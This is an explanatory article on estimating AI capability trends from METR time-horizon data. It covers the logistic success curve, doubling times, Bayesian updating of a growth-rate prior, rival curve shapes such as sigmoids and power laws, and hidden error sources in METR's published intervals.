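# Updating estimates of AI capability trends when new evaluation data arrives

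## What a capability trend is and how it is estimated

A capability trend measures how fast AI systems improve. An evaluator runs successive models through the same tests, plots each model's score against its release date, draws the best-fitting line and reports the slope. The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit. METR estimates the length of software tasks a model can complete and how many months that length takes to double. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian credit METR's chart of this trend with helping to set off calls for a slowdown in AI development.

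Eventually a new model lands well above the trend line, and people ask what the doubling time is now. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a case from early 2026. In January, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best model at the end of the year would reach 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Weeks later, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Anthropic had released it only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A doubling time of seven months would have predicted an increase from five hours to about 6.4 over that period.

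The trend looks too slow, but its prediction of 6.4 hours for Opus 4.6 is within METR's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. Anyone who still has to give a number needs to know how the trend line is estimated.

### How METR makes a time horizon

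A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate (50% unless another is given). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure with about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors.

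Every task needs a human time. For the longer tasks METR hired professionals with, on average, about five years of relevant experience, and took the geometric mean of their successful attempts, which gives less pull to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. The paper draws on more than 800 human attempts, 2,529 hours of work in all. Even so, 21 tasks had no usable timing, and the researchers estimated the length of those themselves. (In METR's later, larger suite an expert's value stands in for 29% of the tasks, by Nguyen and Fithian's count.)

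These times reflect the pace of a competent outsider. When METR gave contractors some issues from its own code repository, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. On one issue, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor needed 81. A two-hour horizon therefore means work that a new hire or freelancer might do in two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon is also not a measure of how long the model runs.

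The models then attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues gave each model about eight runs at every task and marked each run as a success or a failure. To these results they fitted a curve for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, which is why h is the 50% horizon. A computer searches for the h and β that best match the recorded successes and failures, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large group of similar ones.

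If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 1, the bracketed term for a four-hour task is log(60/240), about −1.39, and the curve gives a 20% chance of success. For a fifteen-minute task, the term is log(60/15), about 1.39, and the chance is 80%.

The same step gives the 80% horizon for any model. Since σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is log 4, setting β(log h − log t) equal to log 4 and solving for t yields

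80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.77 and 1. For OpenAI's o3, with a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, that ratio would put the 80% horizon somewhere between 18 and 28 minutes. (Published values of β depend on the logarithm. Nguyen and Fithian use base 2, and a slope of 1 in the formula above becomes 0.69 in theirs.)

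h and β determine the whole curve, including both the 50% and 80% figures, so the 80% figure is not an independent check on the 50% one. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR pointed out that a model that gets better at very long tasks can have a lower 80% horizon simply because the curve has flattened.

A model may succeed consistently on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, breaks down GPT-5's performance on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes METR's first estimate of the model's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

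### From horizons to a doubling time

Release dates play no part in any of this. As Nguyen and Fithian stress, nothing in the curve-fitting forces horizons to grow exponentially, so the growth is an empirical finding. Dates come in at a separate stage, when the evaluator takes the horizons of the frontier models (those among the most capable when they came out) and fits a straight line to their logarithms:

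log₂ h = a + g × release date

If dates are in years and logarithms are to base 2, the slope g is the growth rate in doublings per year. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by g.

For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. This is the "about seven months" that people still quote. Comparing the two ends of the series gives a rough check. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds and o3 had one of 110 minutes. That is a ratio of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings in about 74 months, which works out to 6.3 months per doubling. The regression gives a longer doubling time partly because it uses all the models in between, and o3 sits above the fitted line.

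Seven months was the first estimate and is not the current value. METR has since used larger suites and published newer estimates, most recently in the capability update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026).

Doubling times are easy to quote but hard to compare, because the same one-month reduction can mean different increases in growth rate. Going from seven months to six adds 0.29 doublings a year, while going from four months to three adds a whole one. Growth rates avoid this problem, so they are the better scale for combining estimates. The last column below shows the effect on a forecast, giving the time a two-hour horizon would take to reach 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues treat as one month of human work.

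| Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth in a year | From 2 hours to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.71 | about 3.3-fold | 45 months |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 4-fold | 38 months |
| 4 months | 3.0 | 8-fold | 26 months |
| 3 months | 4.0 | 16-fold | 19 months |

The other widely used scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks (Epoch AI listed 41 in June 2026) into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method. It comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that uses test results to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Epoch AI assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. These are linked by an S-shaped curve, which rises from about the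 score guessing would earn, for models far below the benchmark's difficulty, to nearly 100% for models far above it. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale, as long as other models connect them. METR's curve has the same shape but uses human time as the measure of difficulty. That makes its units far easier to understand, but it requires assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, which Nguyen and Fithian dispute for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. ECI points have no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. When the index came out, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. By that conversion, a seven-month doubling time equals about 8.6 points a year and a four-month one equals 15.

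### What moves when an estimate moves

People who say that METR has "revised the trend" may mean that it changed its estimate of one model's level, of the slope of the line, or of a change in the slope. These estimates can change separately, and a mistake that makes one badly wrong may not affect another.

If METR discovered that all its tasks take people twice as long as it had thought, every model's horizon would double. The trend line would shift up by one doubling but keep the same slope. At seven months per doubling, any date read off the line would come seven months sooner. Having too many easy tasks in a suite has a similar effect, because it raises the horizons of old and new models alike. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in the horizon of any particular model. According to METR's January note, the error bars on a single model have historically been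 about a factor of two in each direction, so it matters little whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

If the mistake affects only the longest tasks, the horizons of older models hardly change, because those models fail the tasks anyway, but the horizons of the newest models do change, and the end of the trend line bends up or down. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised the worry that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks, most of which have no human timings, could distort how much progress seemed to speed up in 2025. A recent change in slope is also estimated from less data than the overall trend. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of a faster trend in 2024 and 2025 but had little confidence in it, with only seven frontier models in that period.

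It matters just as much why a number has changed. The usual reasons are new models, a changed test and a changed analysis, and METR's log of updates has an example of each within a few months. On 20 February 2026 METR added Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which provided new evidence about progress. It had also replaced its original task suite with a larger one, and a changed test gives old models new horizons too. Then on 3 March, with the models and tasks unchanged, it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a curve-fitting setting that keeps the fitted values away from extremes. Such changes can add up. One of METR's explanatory answers gives GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, while Lee's April 2026 summary of METR's chart gives the same model 3 hours. The ECI also shifts in this way, because Epoch AI fits all its data jointly, so a new benchmark can slightly change the score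 of a model whose own results have stayed the same.

People should reconsider how fast AI is improving when a new model is evaluated. If the new data only corrects an earlier figure, they should replace the old figure with the new one, because averaging the two would count the same runs twice, once with the mistake still in them.

How far to move an estimate in response to real news is a question of probability. For example, someone who weighs herself every week might believe that she weighs 70 kilograms and be 95% sure that the truth lies between 68 and 72. That range is her 95% interval, 70 is her central estimate, and the whole spread of probability over possible weights is her prior. On holiday, she weighs herself on the hotel's scale, and it reads 76. Unfamiliar scales are often several kilograms out, so she might move her central estimate only to 70.5 or 71. Her updated belief is her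 posterior, and it will serve as the prior for the next reading. If the 76 had come from a scale she had good reason to trust, such as her doctor's, she would have moved her estimate much further.

METR computes its intervals by redrawing tasks and runs at random thousands of times and recalculating the time horizon each time. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the results. METR's early estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval reflects chance variation in which tasks were in the suite and how the runs went, but not possible errors in the human completion times. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wider, from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours.

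## Setting a prior and updating it

Forecasters of AI progress need to write down their rough estimate of current capabilities, and how far off an evaluation could be, before the next result comes out, because afterwards it is hard to recall what would have been a surprise.

The first step is to choose a distribution for the growth rate. The example below uses a normal distribution centred on 1.71 doublings a year (seven months per doubling) with a standard deviation of 0.40, which puts 95% of the probability on doubling times between about 5 and 13 months. Kwa and colleagues published an interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time, which corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.17. A prior should be wider because their interval covers only chance variation in past results, and next year may not resemble the past.

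The forecaster also needs to estimate the probability that the trend has already broken, and guess the new rate if it has. Weighting the possible curve shapes matters little for forecasts of the next few months but a great deal for forecasts several years out.

The forecaster can use these to predict the next model's result. Suppose the trend line is at 4 hours and the next frontier model is due in six months. At 1.71 doublings a year, the line will rise 0.86 doublings to 7.2 hours by then. That prediction has three sources of uncertainty, given here as standard deviations in doublings: the rate (0.40 a year, so 0.2 over half a year), the scatter of models around the line (say 0.4) and measurement error (about 0.5, if METR's usual factor of two in each direction is a 95% range). Their squares sum to 0.45, so the combined standard deviation is 0.67 and the 95% range is 2.9 to 18 hours. A 12-hour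 result would be well within that range, even though it would look dramatic on a chart.

A result outside the range is a reason to rethink the assumptions as well as the numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends that policymakers decide in advance which observable events will trigger a reassessment. One of its examples is AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

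### Combining the prior with new evidence

Suppose new evidence, from models and tasks that played no part in the prior, gives 3.0 doublings a year (four months per doubling) with a standard error of 0.60. These numbers are invented for illustration. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' theorem reduces to a weighted average, in which each estimate's weight is its precision, or one divided by the square of its standard deviation:

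prior precision = 1/0.40² = 6.25

evidence precision = 1/0.60² = 2.78

posterior mean = (6.25 × 1.71 + 2.78 × 3.0)/(6.25 + 2.78) = 2.11

posterior standard deviation = 1/√(6.25 + 2.78) = 0.33

The evidence has 31% of the total precision, so the central estimate moves 31% of the way from 1.71 to 3.0. The updated estimate is 2.11 ± 0.33 doublings a year, or a doubling time of about 5.7 months.

Applying the same weights to the months would give 0.69 × 7 + 0.31 × 4, or 6.1 months. The gap is easier to understand with equal weights, where averaging the months gives 5.5 and averaging the rates gives 5.1. If AI progresses for one year at each pace, it completes 1.71 + 3.0 = 4.71 doublings in 24 months, or one every 5.1 months. If it instead completes one doubling at each pace, the average doubling takes 5.5 months. Rates also have the advantage of roughly symmetrical errors, because the regression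 estimates the slope. Errors in months are lopsided, with one standard deviation either side of the 7-month prior running from 5.7 to 9.2 months.

### Leaving room for a break

The calculation so far assumes that both figures describe one unchanging growth rate. Suppose the forecaster instead gives a 20% chance, before seeing the evidence, that a break has moved the rate to about 2.5 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The prior mean across both possibilities then rises slightly to 1.87 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 6.4 months.

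The new reading of 3.0 supports whichever hypothesis made it more likely. With no break, the forecaster would have expected a reading around 1.71, with a spread of √(0.40² + 0.60²) = 0.72. A bell curve with that centre and spread has a height of 0.112 at 3.0. With a break, the expected reading was 2.5, with a spread of √(0.8² + 0.60²) = 1.0, and the height at 3.0 is 0.352. The reading therefore favours a break by 0.352/0.112, or 3.15 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds of 20 to 80 by this ratio gives 0.25 × 3.15 = 0.79, or a 44% probability of a break.

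Under the break hypothesis, precision weighting gives a rate of 2.82 doublings a year. The overall mean is then 0.56 × 2.11 + 0.44 × 2.82 = 2.42 doublings a year, or a doubling time of about 5.0 months. The standard deviation is 0.54, much larger than the 0.33 from the simpler calculation, because the forecaster is now also uncertain which of the two hypotheses is true.

The prior chance of a break has a large effect on the answer, with the reading itself held fixed:

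| Prior chance of a break | Chance after the reading | Central rate, doublings a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.11 | 5.7 months |
| 5% | 14% | 2.21 | 5.4 months |
| 20% | 44% | 2.42 | 5.0 months |
| 50% | 76% | 2.65 | 4.5 months |

The top row describes a forecaster who updates too slowly. Suppose the true rate is 3.0 doublings a year and three independent readings all come out at 3.0. The forecaster whose prior allows no break then estimates a doubling time of 4.9 months, with a 95% interval of 1.93 to 2.96 doublings a year, which excludes the value of all three readings. The forecaster who started with a 20% chance of a break estimates 4.3 months.

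Expecting a break before every reading is no better, because the looser prior gives a new reading 64% of the weight instead of 31%. Even if the true rate stays at 1.71 doublings a year, a reading can easily be one standard error too low or too high. The difference between those two readings changes the estimate by 0.77 doublings a year for a forecaster who always expects a break, and by 0.37 for one who expects a steady trend.

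*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that people who do not understand what drives a trend should by default expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Under the simplest version of this rule, a trend that has held for T years has an s/(T + s) probability of changing within the next s years. Dating the current era of AI from 2019 makes T seven years, and the post gives a 22% chance of a change within the next two.

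The weak point is the choice of starting date. By the post's reasoning, T should be measured from the last change in the trend's shape. Many people see a change around September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning" models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Measured from then, T was about 20 months when the post appeared, and the chance of a change within two years rises to about 55%. The rule also doesn't predict whether the trend will speed up or slow down, so a forecaster who uses it should allow for a slowdown too.

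### Evidence that is not new

The 31% weight is valid only if the two estimates are independent. The seven-month estimate already uses models from 2023, 2024 and early 2025, and a fit to models released since 2023 uses many of them again. A forecaster who treats the second fit as new evidence counts those models twice.

The general formula for two estimates whose errors have a correlation ρ gives the second one a weight of

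(σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations. With ρ at zero, this is the 31% above. With ρ at 0.5, the weight falls to 14%, the central estimate moves only to 1.89 doublings a year (6.3 months), and the standard deviation barely shrinks, from 0.40 to 0.39. Half a correlation takes away more than half of the update.

The prior and the new data can still overlap when the test changes. When METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, the new doubling time fell within the confidence interval of the old one. But METR warned that those intervals describe what an entirely new set of tasks might have given, and its two suites share many tasks. Results from new models on an old suite are also only partly independent of earlier results, because, as METR notes, the performance of different models is correlated. The cleanest solution is to build the prior from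 older models only, or to discard the earlier summary and fit all the raw results once.

A subtler way to count data twice is to form the break hypothesis after seeing the data. Someone who proposes a break to a rate of exactly 3.0 after seeing a reading of 3.0 gets a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1 instead of 3.15. This raises the probability of a break from 44% to 60% and shortens the estimated doubling time from 5.0 months to 4.5, with no further measurement. Trying many possible dates for the break and keeping the best one inflates the evidence further. A forecaster who does not know the date should divide the original 20% among the candidate dates before looking at the data. If the prior is set this way, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision.

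### The shape of the curve

A growth rate and a probability that the trend will break are enough to forecast the next year or so. Longer forecasts depend mainly on the shape of the curve, which the existing data barely constrain.

The clearest demonstration is statistician Jonas Moss's reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). Moss estimated the horizons and the trend together, using a Bayesian model from educational testing that allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Moss compared four versions of the model that differed only in how ability grows over time. In the linear version, ability rises steadily, so the horizon grows exponentially. In the quadratic version, ability grows at an increasing rate. In the power-law version, growth can speed up or slow down, and in the saturating version, ability levels off at a ceiling.

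All four curves fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, which Moss treats as a tie. In the linear version, the doubling time was 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's recent figure. But the four curves reach longer horizons years apart. The table gives Moss's average dates for horizons of one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals in brackets.

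| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

When several curve shapes fit the data equally well, the data don't change their relative weights. Suppose one forecaster gives 70% to the linear curve and 10% each to the quadratic, the power law and saturation, while another gives 20% to the linear curve, 35% each to the quadratic and the power law, and 10% to saturation. If we treat Moss's intervals as roughly normal, the first forecaster's weights imply an 11% chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2027 and the second's imply 38%, even though both have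 read the same data and may agree on every past horizon. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, but the estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior because the data contained almost no information about it.

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the four curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. He guessed that the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data. The scores were even closer, within about three points of each other, but the older AI models introduced a kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

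The refit answers Kwa's objection about the ranking, but the kink is a problem for all four curves. It suggests that a shape with a break belongs on the list, and Moss did not fit one to the full data. (Epoch AI did include such shapes in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compared eight curves on data they had not seen, and it still could not pin down a precise growth rate.)

Kwa and Moss also disagreed about 80% horizons. Moss claimed that METR overstated them roughly tenfold, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate at any length. Kwa answered that METR's curves already reflect the mix of hard and easy tasks, because METR fits each curve to all the runs at every length. Moss conceded misdescribing METR's method.

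Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's model treated errors in estimated task length as real differences in difficulty. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had human timings. In March 2026 METR judged that more complex models, including Bayesian ones, were relatively unlikely to move its results outside the published intervals. Moss's low figures therefore look doubtful, but the dispute is mostly about the level of the horizons. Even Moss's numbers shift the date of a one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve.

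The list of shapes also depends on what the vertical axis measures. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So the underlying ability could be accelerating even if the trend is a straight line in METR's units.

The choice of success rate can have a similar effect. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one participant argues that horizons measured relative to human performance probably follow a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The participant bases this on theory and on AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, but accepts that METR's horizons, which use a fixed success rate, are probably exponential. Whether growth is exponential or faster therefore depends on which quantity the forecaster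 is tracking.

### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) defend a saturating curve more firmly than Moss does. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they argue that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 frontier models, the latest of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. A sigmoid grows almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its midpoint (the inflection point) and then flattens out. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, whereas Kwa and colleagues had placed any inflection far in the future.

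Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They measured errors in minutes, while METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, those on old models hardly count. A curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of 200 seconds instead of 2 would be wrong by a factor of 100 but add only 11 to the sum of squared errors, while a 10% miss on a horizon of 110 minutes would add 121. The sigmoid has the lower error mainly because it follows the last few models closely, which its one extra parameter helps it do, and because it was tested on the same data used to fit it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that they tested no curve on unseen data.

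The fitted curve also implies a ceiling of about four hours, because a sigmoid is at half its maximum at its inflection point, and the longest horizons at that point, in June 2025, were around two hours. When the paper appeared in February 2026, METR had already estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, though the interval extended well below four. Less than two weeks later, METR added Opus 4.6 at around 14.5 hours, which it later revised to about 12. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* plots the next model released after the analysis against the published curve, as a warning against assuming that a trend will bend just when someone studies it.

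Some of the gap comes from the change of task suite, because METR's newer tasks raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same 55% gives about six hours, slightly above the lower bound of Opus 4.6's revised interval. The measurement therefore makes the simple sigmoid very unlikely but doesn't quite rule it out.

In the paper's second model, an AI system's horizon is the product of its base capability and a reasoning factor, each of which follows its own sigmoid. Base capability reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. On this account, progress looked exponential because a new technology began improving quickly just as gains from the old one were slowing. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* itself points out that air speed records followed this pattern. Jets replaced propellers, each generation hit its limits, and eventually no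 successor came.

Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several sigmoids grows exponentially, then more slowly, and finally levels off. The proof fixes the number of technologies in advance, so a plateau has to follow. They acknowledge that progress in their model stops without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. The theorem also fits the recent record badly. The logarithm of a sigmoid always bends downwards, so a product of rising sigmoids can only slow down on METR's logarithmic scale, but METR's doubling time has become shorter. The model they fit to the data can speed up, but only because it adds reasoning as a boost that switches on with o1-preview. It therefore predicts a plateau because it assumes no further breakthroughs, even though it includes one to explain past progress.

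The disagreement is therefore about how often breakthroughs arrive, which 15 horizons cannot settle. The paper treats continued exponential growth as plausible and states that it does not offer a rigorous forecast. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML keeps the disclaimer but has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

This second model gives nearly the same forecasts as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so only later measurements can distinguish the two. METR's old suite was poorly suited to this because METR considers the suite's measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and a test that runs out of hard tasks will show a plateau whether or not AI has reached one.

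In November 2026 METR released an updated chart with much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues also describe capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that a separate METR study of Anthropic found that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising faster since October 2025 than before.

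None of this looks like a plateau, but the evidence is strongest for tasks that a computer can grade. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, on OpenAI's research work, the length of task its systems complete at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Slower growth on messier work is compatible with either a ceiling or exponential growth with a longer doubling time.

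A forecaster who gave saturation a 20% probability at the start of 2026 should now put very little on a ceiling of a few hours. Some of the 20% should move to curves that keep rising. The rest should go to ceilings well above the longest horizons measured so far, because a curve with such a high ceiling still makes almost the same predictions as an exponential.

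## How much weight one new measurement deserves

How far a forecaster should move after a new result depends on the result's standard error, which can be worked out from METR's published 95% intervals. On a logarithmic scale, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide (1.96 on each side), so

standard error in doublings = log₂(upper end/lower end)/3.92

METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, which gave it two intervals for Claude Opus 4.5. On the old suite, the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, a width of 3.53 doublings and a standard error of 0.90 doublings. On the new suite, which has more long tasks, it ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and the standard error fell to 0.54 doublings.

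Suppose a forecaster expects the next frontier model to have a horizon of 5 hours, and it comes out at 10, one doubling higher. The forecaster is unsure where the trend line is (a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings) and knows that individual models scatter around the line (another 0.3). The weight of the new result is then

0.5²/(0.5² + 0.3² + standard error²)

| Standard error of the result | Rise in the trend line | New level of the line | Best guess for the model itself |
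|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (Opus 4.5, first suite) | 0.22 doublings | 5.8 hours | 6.1 hours |
| 0.54 (Opus 4.5, second suite) | 0.40 doublings | 6.6 hours | 7.3 hours |
| 0 (a perfect measurement) | 0.74 doublings | 8.3 hours | 10 hours |

Even a perfect measurement would not move the trend line all the way to the new data point, because one model can be unusually good for its date. The values in the last column are higher because a model's own horizon includes its deviation from the trend line.

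One new measurement changes the estimated doubling time less than people expect. For example, ten models might be released at even intervals over two years, with the first nine exactly on a trend that doubles every four months and the tenth above it by one doubling. An ordinary regression, which treats all ten results as equally reliable, gives a doubling time of 3.70 months. If the tenth result has a standard error of 0.90 doublings and the others 0.50, weighting each result by its precision gives 3.85 months.

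METR's intervals are often lopsided. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which implies a standard error of 0.93 doublings. But the lower end is only 1.2 doublings below the 12-hour estimate, while the upper end is 2.5 above it. When a result beats the forecast, its weight should depend on how easily a model with a shorter true horizon could have produced it, so the lower side is the better guide. That side alone implies a standard error of 0.60 doublings. The seven-month trend predicted 6.4 hours for this model. With the same uncertainties as before, the estimated level of the trend rises to 7.3 hours using the whole interval and 8.0 hours using the lower side.

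That is a real update, but the new estimate is still well below 12 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra also declined to take the 12 hours literally, but she concluded that her forecasts had been much too conservative.

The number of different tasks near a model's horizon limits how precisely that horizon can be estimated. *how to game the metr plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that METR's first suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Repeated runs of the same task don't make up for this, because their results tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that all of a model's runs on a task would agree about 60% of the time if the runs were independent, but in METR's data they agree 83% of the time. An eighth attempt at the same task therefore adds very little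 information, and a standard error calculated from the total number of runs would be too small. METR's intervals account for this agreement because its procedure resamples whole families of similar tasks as well as single tasks and runs.

### What the interval leaves out

Two reanalyses estimate how large the errors missing from METR's intervals could be. Alexander Barry wrote one as a note for METR in March 2026. The other, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carries the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and doubling times.

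| Source of error | Effect on 50% horizons | Models most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Regularization mistake, since corrected | Recent horizons up to 20% too high | Newest |
| Choice of success curve | Reasonable alternatives up to 35% lower | Newest |
| Random errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% too high, plausibly 0 to 60% | Newest |
| A common error in all human times | A factor of 2.3 in either direction | All |
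| Ignoring failed human attempts | Counting them raises horizons 28–47% | All |

An error in a single formula can distort a trend, as the regularization mistake did. METR's fitting procedure penalized steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too flat. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data fix its curve at the short end, and flattening the curve moves the 50% point to longer tasks. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, and flattening the curve moves the 50% point to shorter tasks. Although METR used the same procedure for every model, the error therefore did not cancel out. It lowered the estimated horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, which made progress look faster.

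The corrected curve still has a related weakness. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail trivial ones, and those failures flatten the whole fitted curve. Barry tested this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Of the alternatives Barry tried, the one that best predicted results on unseen task families gives all models the same slope and puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 8.4 hours.

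Barry worries most about random errors in task lengths. He estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. Tasks with overestimated lengths are more likely to end up among the longest in the suite, so a model that solves the longest tasks gets too much credit.

Barry estimated the size of the effect by simulation and extrapolation, a method that adds extra noise to the task lengths, records how much the horizon rises, and then extrapolates back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6 this gives a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published figure. But the extrapolation is shaky, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. A cruder check, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered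 recent horizons by only 10–15%.

Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has made public changed most models' horizons by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five public machine-learning optimisation tasks. On four of the five, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0–50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. The drop could mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. Barry suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. If so, METR's interval already covers that uncertainty, and a forecaster who widened the interval again would count it twice.

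The other corrections overlap too, because several correct the same overly flat curve. After adjusting for noise, Barry's four usable versions of the success curve all put Opus 4.6 between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. It would be wrong to subtract 35% for the curve and then another 30% for noise.

A forecaster could apply a single 30% reduction and treat the range of 0 to 60% as a 95% interval. Opus 4.6's result then becomes 8.4 hours, and its standard error rises only from 0.93 to 0.99. Against the forecast of 6.4 hours, the trend level goes up to 6.7 hours instead of 7.3. Almost all of that difference comes from moving the result and hardly any from widening its interval, so a forecaster who responds to a known bias by adding a bit of uncertainty has not dealt with it. (The calculation assumes that the forecast itself needs no correction, which is roughly right for a trend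 built on models before Opus 4.5.)

### Errors that all models share

An error shared across the human times is the largest error in the table, but it affects the trend least. Its factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, which is more than the standard error of any result above. However, ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

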